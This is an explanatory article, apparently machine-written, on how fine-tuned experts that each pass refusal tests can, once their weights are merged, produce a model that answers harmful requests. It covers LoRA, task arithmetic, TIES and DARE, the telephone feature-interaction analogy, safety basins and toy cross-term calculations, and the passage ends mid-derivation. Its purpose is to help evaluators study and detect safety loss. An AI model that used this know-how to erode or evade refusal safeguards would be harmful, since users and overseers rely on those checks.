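# When independently safe fine-tuned experts combine into unsafe behaviour

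## Adapters, merging and what it means to call an expert safe

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a network computes. Merged language models are usually made from fine-tuned versions of the same starting model, such as one for mathematics and another for medical questions. Merging needs no further training and produces a single model the same size as each original, which can often do much of what each original could.

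Developers often test the parent models for safety one at a time, before anyone merges them. Whether the results still hold for the merged model depends on what was merged, which merging rule was used, and what the tests measured.

### Fine-tuning and the low-rank adapter

A developer who wants a language model for a particular job rarely trains one from nothing. It is cheaper to take an existing model and continue its training on a smaller set of examples from the job, which is fine-tuning. The starting model is the base model, and each fine-tuned version is an expert. (The word is generous. It covers a model tuned for a tone of voice as well as one tuned for algebra.)

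Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each expert takes up as much storage as the base model. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, that meant 350 gigabytes per expert, according to Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Their remedy, low-rank adaptation, leaves the base model's weights frozen and learns a small correction to some of them. Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. Training adjusts two thin matrices instead: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number such as 4 or 8. The layer then multiplies its input by

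W + BA

where it used to multiply by W. B starts at zero, so BA starts at zero too, and training begins from an exact copy of the base model. In practice a fixed scaling constant multiplies BA, which one can treat as part of BA.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, as in the example in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. B and A together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only two of the matrices in each attention layer, which cut the file to store from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred such experts plus one copy of the base model would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full models.

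The pair of matrices, B and A, is the adapter, or LoRA. It does nothing alone because the product BA is a set of changes to a specific weight matrix, W. Once someone has computed W + BA and stored the result, the model runs at its ordinary speed, and its weights don't show which part came from the adapter.

### Task vectors and the rules for merging

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the change itself a name. Write all the weights of the base model as one long list θ₀, and all the weights of expert i as a list θᵢ. The expert's task vector is the difference:

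τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

For an expert made with LoRA, the task vector is BA in every matrix the adapter touches and zero everywhere else. A merge puts several task vectors on the base model at once:

merged model = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Each λ is a mixing weight. With a single task vector, λ = 1 gives the expert and λ = 0 gives the base model.

Linear averaging takes the mean of the experts, weight by weight, so the mixing weights in the formula sum to one. Two experts get a half each, and four get a quarter each. Task-vector addition uses the same formula without that condition. It may give each of four experts a mixing weight of 1, for a total of 4, or a smaller value that the developer chooses by testing several on held-out examples, as Ilharco and colleagues did. Averaging dilutes every expert's change and keeps the merged model between its parents, while addition can keep every change at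 full strength and move the model farther from the base than any parent.

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) show how much this matters in *Audit Before You Merge*. They merged four public adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the unmerged model scored 70.7%. The merge scored 60.3% with every adapter at full weight and 70.5% with every adapter at half weight. On HumanEval, a programming test, the unmerged model scored 62.8%, the full-weight merge 44.5% and the half-weight merge 56.1%. Even the half-weight merge was not an average, because the four adapter weights summed to two rather than one.

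Three other merging rules are common. One is SLERP (spherical linear interpolation), which blends two models along an arc instead of the straight line used in averaging, so that the length of the weight vector does not shrink on the way. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) multiply the two models' weight vectors by sin((1 − t)Ω)/sin Ω and sin(tΩ)/sin Ω, where Ω is the angle between the vectors and t runs from 0 to 1. Two experts from one base model usually point in almost the same direction, and for a small angle these factors are very nearly 1 − t and t, so SLERP gives almost the same result as plain averaging. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in *Arcee's MergeKit* when they merged a medical model with a chat model. Averaging and SLERP scored within half a percentage point of each other on all six benchmarks.

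TIES deals with experts that push the same weight in opposite directions. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule that first trims each task vector to its largest entries (the top 20% by default) and resets the rest to zero. For each weight, the rule then finds the sign with the greater total movement and averages only the changes that have that sign.

DARE prepares task vectors for merging by setting a random share p of each vector's entries to zero and multiplying the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected value of every entry unchanged. Addition, TIES or another rule then merges the vectors. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that they could drop 90% of the entries, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of task performance. Because DARE chooses the entries at random, merging the same experts with different random draws produces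 different models.

A single weight shows how far the rules diverge. Say three experts change it by +0.05, +0.03 and −0.02. Averaging moves the base model's weight by +0.02. Addition at full weight moves it by +0.06, and TIES by +0.04 if all three changes survive the trimming and the result goes on at full weight. DARE with p = 0.9 would first turn the +0.05 into either 0 or +0.50. "The merge of A, B and C" therefore does not yet pick out a model. One has to add the rule, the mixing weights and, for DARE, the random draw. (Some later rules also include steps meant to protect refusals in particular.)

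It is a little surprising that merging works, since a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors from eight image-classification experts and kept, on average, 98.9% of the separate experts' accuracy. The best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. The usual explanation, which Song and Zheng set out, is that experts from one base model stay close together, in a region where the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) remains low along the straight line between them. This explanation concerns only the loss on the tasks in question, so it does not cover the refusal of harmful requests unless that was one of the tasks.

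### Why people merge, and where the parts come from

The obvious alternative is to train one model on all the tasks together. Yadav and colleagues give the standard objections that joint training is expensive, requires working out how to mix the datasets, and needs access to all of them at once. Often that access is impossible because the data is private or belongs to different owners. Merging needs only the weights and very little hardware. MergeKit, an open-source tool by Goddard and colleagues, reads a short configuration file and can run on a laptop with no graphics processor.

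Fine-tuned models are also plentiful. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a public hub where anyone can upload and download models, counted more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in its March 2026 report. More than 113,000 of those models were derived from one family, Alibaba's Qwen. In a later report, which Constellation Research quotes, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026. A beginner can now make an adapter. In the code example in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), switching on LoRA takes two additional commands.

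Adapters alone number in the hundreds of thousands on the hub, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected those for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and excluded any with missing licences, unusual formats or broken weights, which left 958, all from ordinary users rather than their own laboratory.

The labels on these files can be unreliable. Aharon and colleagues checked whether 80 randomly chosen public adapters declared exactly the base model they would modify, and whether their updates were large enough to have any effect. Only 7.5% passed. Of the adapters that would load, 66% had a mismatched base model. This matters because a task vector is defined relative to a particular base model. In one comparison, a full-weight merge lost 21.7 percentage points on GSM8K when the set included an adapter trained on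 Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1, and 9.2 points when the set was cleaned up. The two checks cover only provenance, and an adapter can pass both and still be harmful, as the paper notes.

People who merge public models also don't necessarily look for harm afterwards. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged varying selections from twelve public experts for each of four base models and scored the results on sixteen benchmarks of things like commonsense, science and medical knowledge. None of the benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. That was a reasonable choice for a study of capability, but a merged model could do well on all sixteen even if it no longer refused such requests.

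### What a safety test of one expert covers

A safety property is a stated requirement on a model's behaviour, for instance that it refuses at least 99% of a given set of harmful requests. To test for it, an evaluator usually gives the model a fixed list of prompts, often a few hundred requests it should refuse, and collects the replies. A judge then labels each reply. The judge may be a search for stock refusal phrases, a small classifier, or another language model with written instructions on what counts as harmful.

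The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines to answer, and the harmful-response rate is the share that draw a reply with harmful content. The two need not sum to 100%, because a reply that is garbled, evasive or based on a misunderstanding of the question can fall into neither group. This matters particularly for merges, because a merge that damages a model's general competence could lower both rates, and someone who looked only at the harmful-response rate would conclude that the merge had made the model safer. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on both rates, so careful evaluators also count refusals on a set of harmless prompts.

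Ilharco and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, with toxic language as the harm. They generated 1,000 outputs from GPT-2 Large, an early language model, and a classifier marked 4.8% of them as toxic. After fine-tuning on toxic comments, the figure was 57%. Subtracting that toxic expert's task vector from the base model reduced the base model's figure from 4.8% to 0.8%. The same task vector produced the worst model in the comparison and one of the best, depending only on its mixing weight. So it makes little sense to call a task vector safe or unsafe without specifying that weight.

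Sampling also limits the verdict. Suppose an expert refuses 495 of 500 harmful prompts, or 99%. If the prompts were a random sample of all the harmful requests users might make, the 95% confidence interval for the true refusal rate would run from about 97.7% to 99.7%. Usually they aren't. Someone wrote or collected them, perhaps all in English and all as single questions, so the result is weak evidence of how the expert would behave in a long conversation in another language.

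When an expert passes a safety evaluation, the result applies only to the prompts, judge, generation settings and exact weights used in that evaluation. Evaluators can keep the prompts, judge and settings the same from one model to the next, but merging always changes the weights.

Even if the base model, expert A and expert B all pass a safety test with the same prompts and judge, those results don't establish that a merge of A and B is safe. In the space of all possible weights, the three models and the full-weight sum of the two task vectors form the corners of a parallelogram, with the average of A and B at its centre. The evaluators have tested neither the sum nor the average. If the refusal rate varied linearly with the weights, the three tested models would determine the rates for both merges, but a merge could still fail. For example, a base model at 100% and two experts at 99% would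 give a sum at 98%, which fails a 99% requirement that both experts met. In real networks the refusal rate doesn't vary linearly, so the three results don't determine the merges' rates. Telephone engineers had a similar problem with call features that worked separately but failed together, which they called feature interaction.

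## The telephone feature-interaction problem

In telephony, a feature is an optional addition to the basic service of connecting one phone with another, such as call waiting, call forwarding or voice mail. Features became practical once computers began switching calls, because a company could then add one by writing software. According to Reiff-Marganiec's *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* (2002), the first computer-controlled public switch, AT&T's 1ESS, dates from 1965.

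Early clashes between features were manageable because there were few features, most came from the company that made the switch, and experienced designers could find the clashes by hand. Finding them by hand stopped working as features multiplied and governments opened the telephone market to competition. A designer could no longer read the code of every feature on the network, and might not know which others existed. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues note in *Feature interaction* (2002) that developers usually built and tested each feature in isolation or with one particular service. According to *Feature Interactions* (2014), a summary of a Dagstuhl research seminar, the problem became a crisis for the industry in the late 1980s. Bowen and colleagues named the problem in 1989, and researchers held regular workshops on it from 1992.

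Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight common telephone features. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 had interactions that the industry had already specified, 37 in all. Engineers knew of these interactions and had written down what should happen, so this is not a count of malfunctions. Bredereke (2002) notes in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements* that telephone switches had hundreds of features by 2002. Three hundred features form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples.

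### A screened call that gets through

Calder and colleagues describe a case with three telephone users. A subscribes to originating call screening, which refuses outgoing calls to any number on a list, and C is on A's list. B subscribes to call forwarding on busy and has chosen C as the destination. Then A calls B:

1. A dials B's number. The screening feature looks for that number on the list, doesn't find it, and lets the call proceed.
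2. B is already on the phone, so the forwarding feature redirects the call to C.
3. C's phone rings. If C answers, A is talking to someone on the screening list.

Neither feature has malfunctioned, but the network cannot satisfy both subscribers. If it refuses to put the call through to C, B's forwarding fails instead.

A test of the screening feature wouldn't have caught this, because on a network with only the basic service and screening, the number someone dials and the phone that rings always match. A tester could dial thousands of numbers, and the feature would appear to control whom A talks to, when it really controls only what A dials. Calder and colleagues quote Hoover and Rochefort, who regarded this sort of initial "accidental" correctness as a major cause of feature interactions.

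Whether anything has gone wrong also depends on what the screening feature was meant to do. In *Modelling and Analysing User Views of Telecommunications Services*, Thomas (1997) distinguishes dial barring from call barring. Dial barring stops the subscriber from dialling a listed number, but the subscriber can still reach that number through someone else's forwarding. Call barring prevents any connection to a listed number, including one made through forwarding. A's call to B therefore violates call barring but not dial barring. On a network without forwarding, the two features would behave the same way.

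Bredereke shows that it isn't enough to reorder the features so that screening checks the final destination. In his example, parents use screening to restrict a child's calls. The child forwards the family's phone to a forbidden number, then dials the family's own number, and the call goes through. Applying forwarding first would prevent this. But if a subscriber has blocked all long-distance calls and forwards incoming calls to a friend's house in the next town, the network would then treat each forwarded call as a forbidden long-distance call and block it. According to Bredereke, forwarding changes what "the called user" means, so every feature that relies on the idea has to use the new meaning.

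Incoming calls have the same weakness. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) gives an example in which Carol blocks all calls from Alice, and Bob forwards all his calls to Carol. When Alice calls Bob, the forwarding feature sends the call to Carol and replaces Alice's address with Bob's as the source, because Bob is responsible for this part of the call. Carol's blocking feature checks the source address, finds Bob's, and lets the call ring. The changed address also breaks Call Return. If Carol misses the call and uses Call Return, her phone calls Bob, whose forwarding sends the call back to her.

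Voice mail can defeat call blocking without anyone rewriting an address. In the version of blocking that Zave describes, an unwelcome caller hears ringing but no phone rings. Voice mail takes over unanswered calls, so when both features are on, the blocked caller can still leave a message.

Lennox and Schulzrinne's *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony* distinguishes such cases by the intentions of the people involved. An interaction is cooperative if everyone would have preferred to avoid the result, and adversarial if the parties want different things and one is trying to get round another's feature. The child who calls home is an adversary, while Bob may have no idea that Carol is blocking Alice. The network does the same thing in either case, but an adversary will look for combinations that other users would rarely find by accident.

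### The definition

Calder and colleagues give a definition that a whole family of formal methods shares. Write ⊨ for "satisfies" and ⊕ for whatever operation combines features. Suppose that each feature satisfies its own property:

F1 ⊨ p1 and F2 ⊨ p2

The features interact if their combination does not satisfy both properties together:

F1 ⊕ F2 ⊭ p1 ∧ p2

For A, B and C, p1 could be "A never gets through to anyone on the list" and p2 could be "when B's line is busy, calls to B go to C". Thomas includes the network N in the same definition, so the test of the first feature is N ⊕ F1 ⊨ p1 and the test of the pair is N ⊕ F1 ⊕ F2 ⊨ p1 ∧ p2. This form is more accurate because a feature can't run without a network.

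Other definitions are much broader. Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, count an interaction whenever one feature behaves differently because another is present. By that standard, almost any two fine-tuned experts interact, because adding a second task vector nearly always changes the merged model's output probabilities. The property-based definition is more useful for safety because it counts only changes that break a stated requirement.

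It also assumes that each feature works on its own, as Reiff-Marganiec states explicitly. If one part was already defective, its failure in the combination is not an interaction. The same is true of a merge that includes an expert that would have failed its own safety test. Such a merge may well be dangerous, but testing each expert separately would have been enough to find the problem.

### Causes

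The best-known collection of cases comes from Bellcore, the research company that the regional US telephone companies shared after the break-up of AT&T. In *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993) sorted examples by cause, because problems with the same cause may have the same solution. (IN stands for "intelligent network", a design meant to introduce features from competing suppliers faster.) They also intended the collection as a benchmark to show how much of the problem a proposed method covers.

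Au and Atlee worked through a later version with 22 numbered examples, which they count as 23 interactions. Five examples involve one user and one piece of network equipment, and eight involve several of each. Example 12 is the call from A to B that ends at C, and example 9 is the trick of forwarding one's own phone and then calling it.

The benchmark lists three main causes of feature interaction, two of which are violated assumptions and limited network support. In the first, one feature breaks an assumption that another relies on. For example, a screening feature may assume that the dialled number is the call's destination, which is no longer true when the call is forwarded. The second arises because an ordinary phone can send very few signals, so features must share them. Griffeth's example is the "flash", a brief press of the switch that hangs up the phone. Depending on the context,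 a flash can mean "give me a dial tone", "add this person to the call", "switch to the other call" or "drop the last person added". A subscriber with both call waiting and three-way calling who wants to join two separate calls has no signal left to request it.

The third cause is the difficulty of coordinating separate machines. Suppose A calls B, whose line is busy, and asks the network to try again when B hangs up. B hangs up and at the same moment asks the network to return A's call. Each call can then reach a busy line, and this can keep happening if both people keep asking.

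Au and Atlee tested their method on the benchmark, as its makers intended. It detected 11 of the 23 interactions, and they expected it to detect 15 once they had finished one of its checks. Seven of the remaining eight involved features or services that their notation couldn't describe. The eighth was the pair of calls that keep colliding, which their model missed because it had no measure of time.

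Zave's list of causes is longer and less tidy. Most of the cases beside it here are also hers.

| Cause | A telephone case |
|---|---|
| A feature makes an exception to a more general one | Callers can normally hang up when they like, but not on an emergency call |
| The people on a call have conflicting goals | Alice wants to reach Carol, and Carol blocks Alice's calls |
| Several treatments exist for one condition | Call waiting and call forwarding both deal with a call to a busy line |
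| One feature fills a role to which another refers | Forwarding changes who the called person is, and screening depends on who that is |
| A protocol for two parties has to serve more | A conference feature absorbs the keypad tones that a travel company's phone menu needs |
| The technology changes under an old assumption | Call waiting, designed for voice, also interrupts the picture on a video call |
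| Features compete for a shared resource | Three-way calling and call waiting both need a device that the line has only one of |
| One signal has several meanings | "#" is a command to a voice-mail system and ends the current call on a credit-card calling service |

New technology doesn't remove most of these causes. Zave thought internet telephony would help with only one of the eight, signals that have several meanings, and would create many new opportunities for features to interact. That seems right, since most of the causes concern what people want from features and what designers assumed about the rest of the system.

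### Features that change the base service

Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion that already followed. If adding features were also monotonic, anything true of N ⊕ F1 would stay true after F2 was added. So p1 would still hold after adding F2, p2 would still hold after adding F1 (provided the order of combination made no difference), and no pair of features could meet the definition of an interaction.

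Telephone features don't behave like this. On the basic service, a call to B either rings B's phone or gets a busy tone. Forwarding makes that false, because it stops some calls from reaching B and creates new calls to someone else. Calder and colleagues credit Velthuijsen with first pointing out that adding features is non-monotonic in this sense. He suggested logics in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. Most researchers kept ordinary logics and devised special techniques for the exceptions, but Calder and colleagues concluded that any approach to feature interaction has to deal with non-monotonicity somehow.

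In Zave's example, a phone line has a feature, B1, that sends callers to voice mail under condition E1. The designer then adds a second feature, B2, which forwards calls under condition E2 and has higher priority. When both conditions hold, only B2 acts, so the description "B1 acts whenever E1 holds" is no longer true. Without a priority rule, the designer would have to rewrite B1's condition as "E1 and not E2". Adding a third feature could mean rewriting both conditions.

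### Interactions that people want

The interaction in that example is intended, since the subscriber wanted forwarding to take precedence over voice mail and the priority rule exists to make that happen. Zave complains that most of the literature treats every interaction as bad. She describes a doctor who calls patients from home through a feature that shows them the doctor's professional number. When a patient calls that number back, another feature finds the doctor wherever the doctor is by then, which would be impossible if the patient had called the home phone. In Dagstuhl's example, a car's advanced cruise control is meant to change how basic cruise control behaves.

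The formal check can therefore fail even when the system is doing what its users want. Thomas points out that some features have to override parts of other features or of the network. The clearest example is an emergency call, which the caller can't end by hanging up. This breaks a property of ordinary calls, but for a good reason.

What users want sometimes depends on facts the network doesn't have. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and happens to be at Carol's phone, a call to Alice should go to Carol. If Alice is only borrowing Bob's office while he is on holiday, it shouldn't, because Carol is Bob's secretary and has nothing to do with Alice's calls. Both situations have the same forwarding settings, as Zave points out, so analysing the settings alone can't distinguish a good interaction from a bad one, and someone has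 to state which outcome is right.

In *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems* (1993), Cameron and Velthuijsen divided the proposed remedies into avoidance, detection and resolution, and judged all existing approaches to be partial. Researchers built filters to discard unlikely combinations, held contests in finding interactions, and designed feature managers to settle conflicts during a call. In 2002, Calder and colleagues found that most studies had used small sets of interactions that were already known. They thought formal methods had greatly improved the understanding of the problem without solving it. A 2014 Dagstuhl seminar report still described the problem as "far from being solved", although it also called the telephone work very successful within its own field. Researchers who apply this work to model merging will probably find a clear account of the problem more than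 a finished solution.

### From features to task vectors

Zave writes a system as B + F1 + F2 + …, where B describes the base and + stands for some way of composing features. A merge by addition, θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …, has a similar form. The base service corresponds to the base model θ₀, each feature to a task vector τᵢ, and the composition operator to the merging rule with its mixing weights λᵢ. Thomas's test of one feature on the network, N ⊕ F1 ⊨ p1, corresponds to a safety test of one expert. A feature interaction corresponds to a merge that fails a requirement even though each expert met its own when tested alone.

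For safety, the two requirements are often the same, for example that the model refuses at least 99% of a set of harmful requests. In the telephone case, call barring for A and forwarding for B contradict each other, so no network could deliver both. But if two experts each refuse 99% of the requests, a model can satisfy the requirement, and a merge's failure to meet it can't be blamed on a contradiction between the experts' safety requirements. Safety may still conflict with an expert's purpose. If someone merges an expert that should answer every chemistry question with one that should refuse dangerous ones, some chemistry answers will disappear. The first expert's requirement then fails, but this is a wanted interaction.

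Of the three causes in the benchmark, broken assumptions seem to apply best to merging. Training finds a task vector that works when it is the only change to the base model. Ordinary fine-tuning does not prepare it for a second task vector that changes the same layers, so an expert's refusals may be correct by accident, as A's screening was. Non-monotonicity also applies. Fine-tuning changes the base model's existing weights, so the expert's refusals may differ from the base model's, and may change again in the merge.

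Internet telephony and model merging also get their parts from similar sources. Lennox and Schulzrinne worried about internet telephone features from amateur designers, who might not think about interactions at all, and about competing organisations that had no reason to cooperate. The public adapters that Liu and colleagues collected also came from ordinary users. For some years, one firm could oversee most of the parts of a telephone system, but people who merge models from public hubs have never had such a period.

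The mapping fails at the level of mechanism. Telephone features have states, events and interfaces. Au and Atlee describe a feature as a table in which each row gives a current state, an incoming event, any output and the next state. Features at one end of a call form a stack, and each feature can pass a signal to the next, change it or absorb it. When the hold feature stops the "disconnect" signal from reaching the basic call software, an analyst can identify the signal, the feature that absorbed it and the state of the call at the time.

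Task vectors have no equivalent. They all change the same weights, and merging leaves a single value for each. No signal passes between experts, so there is nothing to intercept, and an engineer who sees the merged model comply with a harmful request can't identify the step at which one expert overrode the other.

Forwarding on busy also does nothing until somebody calls a busy line, so an analyst can rule out interactions between features that are never active in the same call. But a task vector's changes are part of the calculation for every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the expert's task. Two experts on unrelated subjects could therefore interfere with each other's refusals, though we can't tell from the telephone comparison how often this happens.

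Priorities don't transfer well either. A telephone designer can give call forwarding priority over voice mail in the one situation where they conflict. Adding task vectors in a different order gives the same model, and raising an expert's mixing weight strengthens its changes for all prompts. The mixing weight has no real telephone counterpart, since a subscriber either has call forwarding or doesn't. Two telephone features usually either interact or don't, but two experts may interact at one pair of mixing weights and not at another.

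Merging is easier to analyse than telephone features in one respect, because a merging rule is exact and anyone with the files can compute the merged weights. Thomas complains that feature-interaction researchers usually left the combination operator undefined, which makes a formal definition of interaction hard to use. However, merging lacks a comparable description of the parts being combined. An engineer can read in Au and Atlee's tables what call forwarding will do in each state, but nobody can read a task vector that way, and many experts come without a written statement of what they are supposed to do.

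## How combining weight updates can break a safety property

We can work out how adding or averaging weights might produce a model that fails a safety test each expert passes, even though nobody can trace a merged model's harmful answer to one expert's task vector. A numerical score is more useful for this than a pass-or-fail result, so let s be a model's refusal score, and let the model pass its safety test when s is above 0. For a single harmful prompt, s could be the log-odds of refusing, which is positive when the model is more likely to refuse than to answer. The scores in the toy calculations below are invented to show how a failure could happen, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

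### Small losses that add up

Suppose a model passes a safety test if its refusal score is above 0. The base model scores 1, and fine-tuning lowers the score by 0.6 in each of two experts, so each expert scores 0.4 and passes. If the losses add up, adding both task vectors to the base model at full weight gives 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, which fails. Averaging the experts halves each loss and gives 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4, which passes. The full-weight merge fails through additive erosion, in which each expert uses up 60% of the base model's margin and the two together exceed it.

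Testing experts in pairs doesn't rule out erosion. If the score starts at 1 and each expert lowers it by 0.4, one expert leaves it at 0.6 and two leave it at 0.2, but three take it to −0.2.

The average passed for a general reason. Suppose the score is linear in the weights, so that s(θ) = s(θ₀) + g·(θ − θ₀), where g lists how much the score changes per unit of change in each weight. In an average, the mixing weights are never negative and sum to one, so

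s(average) = λ₁s(θ₁) + λ₂s(θ₂) + … + λₙs(θₙ)

The right-hand side is positive because it is an average of positive numbers. With a linear score, any average of safe experts is therefore safe and scores at least as well as the worst of them. If the base model also passes, the same is true when the mixing weights sum to less than one, because the base model gets the remaining weight. This guarantee doesn't hold for larger sums. In the first example, with the same mixing weight λ for both experts, the score is 1 − 1.2λ, so the merge fails once λ reaches about 0.83.

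The result also requires every expert to have passed the same test. *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which each expert meets only its own requirement. Expert A gains one point on score A and loses two on score B, and expert B does the reverse. Their average is half a point worse than the base model on both scores, even though everything is linear. Similarly, one laboratory might test its coding expert only on requests for malware, and another might test its medical expert only on requests for poisons. Both could truthfully report an improvement over the base model, while the average of the two experts could be worse than the base model on both tests.

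The result also doesn't cover TIES, because TIES isn't an average of the experts. Suppose the base model's refusal score is 1.0, and an expert lowers it by 1.5 through a few large weight changes and raises it by 1.0 through many small ones, for a score of 0.5. If TIES trims all the small changes, the score drops to −0.5 before a second expert is added.

The linear-score result is a reasonable first guess about averages but not a guarantee, because real networks are only approximately linear. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, blended the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same starting point. At each layer, the blended model's internal features were often close to the same blend of the two models' features. If refusal depends roughly linearly on those features, averaging should be fairly safe. However,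 Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested a stricter kind of linearity on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that it did not hold. They replaced the network with its straight-line approximation at the base model and added the task vectors of eight image-classification experts. In the smallest network, average accuracy was 71.4% for the real merge and 57.1% for the approximation.

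### Why a pass can hide a lost margin

Erosion of the margin is hard to spot because evaluators usually measure a refusal rate, which may hardly change until the margin is gone. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions and checked at each step how many of 80 harmful prompts still drew a stock refusal phrase. Refusals held steady for some distance around the original model, then fell almost all at once. They call the flat region a safety basin. On a longer list of 520 harmful prompts, the original models all refused at least 97.5%, yet their basins differed in width and depth. A model in the middle of its basin and a model near the edge could therefore get the same result on a safety test.

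Adding task vectors moves a model further from the base model than averaging them does. Ji and colleagues note that if two task vectors each have length r and are at right angles, their sum has length √2 × r, or about 1.41r, and their average has length r/√2, or about 0.71r. Suppose there is a round basin of radius 1.2 around the base model and both task vectors have length 1. Both experts and their average are inside the basin, but their sum is outside. The sum of four mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1 would have length 2. A full-weight merge takes the model this distance in one large step. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) makes a similar point about training, where one large step can leave the basin while many small ones might stay inside.

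Real basins are wider in some directions than in others. *AsFT* (2025) finds that a model can move much farther along the direction from its unaligned version to its aligned one before becoming unsafe than it can along harmful directions at right angles to it. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), more than 90% of random directions left a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's safety score unchanged at a small perturbation size, with 99% statistical confidence. But when the researchers searched for the worst direction, a very short move along it destroyed every ability they tested. In the direction of fine-tuning on an ordinary instruction dataset, the basin was narrower and sharper than in random directions, but not as narrow as in the worst direction. So a merge probably can't move the weights as far safely as the basin's width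 in random directions suggests.

### The term that only a merge contains

When the score isn't linear, a merge can fail even if neither expert has lost any margin. Let u = λ₁τ₁ and v = λ₂τ₂ be the two updates as applied in the merge. Expanding the score to second order around the base model gives

s(θ₀ + u + v) ≈ s(θ₀) + g·u + g·v + ½uᵀHu + ½vᵀHv + uᵀHv

H is the Hessian, a square table with one row and one column per weight. Its entry for weights i and j is how much changing weight j alters the effect of changing weight i. Testing each expert alone covers the terms that contain only its own update, u for the first expert and v for the second. The last term, uᵀHv, contains both updates, so it is zero when either is absent and can't affect a test of a single expert.

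One can isolate the joint effect without any approximation:

I(u, v) = s(θ₀ + u + v) − s(θ₀ + u) − s(θ₀ + v) + s(θ₀)

The interaction contrast is the change from combining two experts beyond the sum of their separate changes. For a smooth loss, Ji and colleagues show that it equals the average of uᵀHv over the parallelogram spanned by the two updates, u and v, where H is the Hessian of the loss. If the curvature nowhere exceeds a bound K, the contrast is at most K times the product of the updates' lengths. The researchers say they have not established such bounds for the language models in their experiments.

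For a toy case, let a and b be the mixing weights of two experts and let

s = 1 − 6ab

Either expert alone scores 1, the same as the base model, because a or b is zero. The equal average has a = b = ½ and scores 1 − 6/4 = −0.5. Adding both at full weight gives −5. Testing one expert alone at every mixing weight wouldn't reveal the failure, since it would score 1 every time. An 80:20 average just passes, with 0.04, while a 75:25 average fails, with −0.125, so a developer who found that one average passes couldn't assume that nearby averages also pass.

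Averaging was safe for a linear score but can be unsafe for a quadratic one. With a quadratic score, the equal average of two experts scores the mean of their scores minus ⅛(τ₁ − τ₂)ᵀH(τ₁ − τ₂). This correction lowers the score when the score curves upward along the straight line between the experts. In the toy case, the mean is 1 and the correction is 1.5, so the merged model scores −0.5.

Halving both mixing weights halves additive erosion but cuts the cross term to a quarter. Additive erosion also gives an interaction contrast of zero. In the first example, with scores of 1, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2, the contrast is −0.2 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 1 = 0. The merge still counts as a feature interaction, but testing only for a non-zero contrast would miss it.

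A language model has billions of weights, so its full Hessian is too large to write down, but only a few combinations of its entries matter for a given pair of experts. *MAP* (2024) treats a model's score as a quadratic function of the mixing weights and estimates the coefficients by evaluating merged models, for example at 20 pairs of mixing weights. Joint training wouldn't leave the cross term unchecked in the same way, because each training step starts from weights that already reflect both tasks. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) reports that adding task vectors differs from training on all the tasks together by a second-order term that depends on curvature, plus smaller higher-order terms.

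Three experts can have a joint effect that no pair has. If a merge's score is s = 1 − 2abc, where a, b and c are the experts' weights, every expert and every pair scores 1, but all three at full weight score −1. Such effects may be small. Kim and Wang (2026), in *HyperFix*, prove under smoothness assumptions that one nonlinear part of the merge error shrinks with the square of the update size, and argue that effects of pairs and triples dominate when updates are small. They trained a small network to correct merges of up to three image-classification experts, then used it on merges of up to eight. But their argument depends on small updates and a smooth loss, and a refusal rate that drops abruptly is not smooth.

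### Averaging LoRA factors separately

LoRA adapters allow a further mistake, which has nothing to do with how the network behaves. An adapter's update is the product BA, so the average of two adapters should be ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). Someone might instead average the B matrices, average the A matrices, and multiply the results:

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

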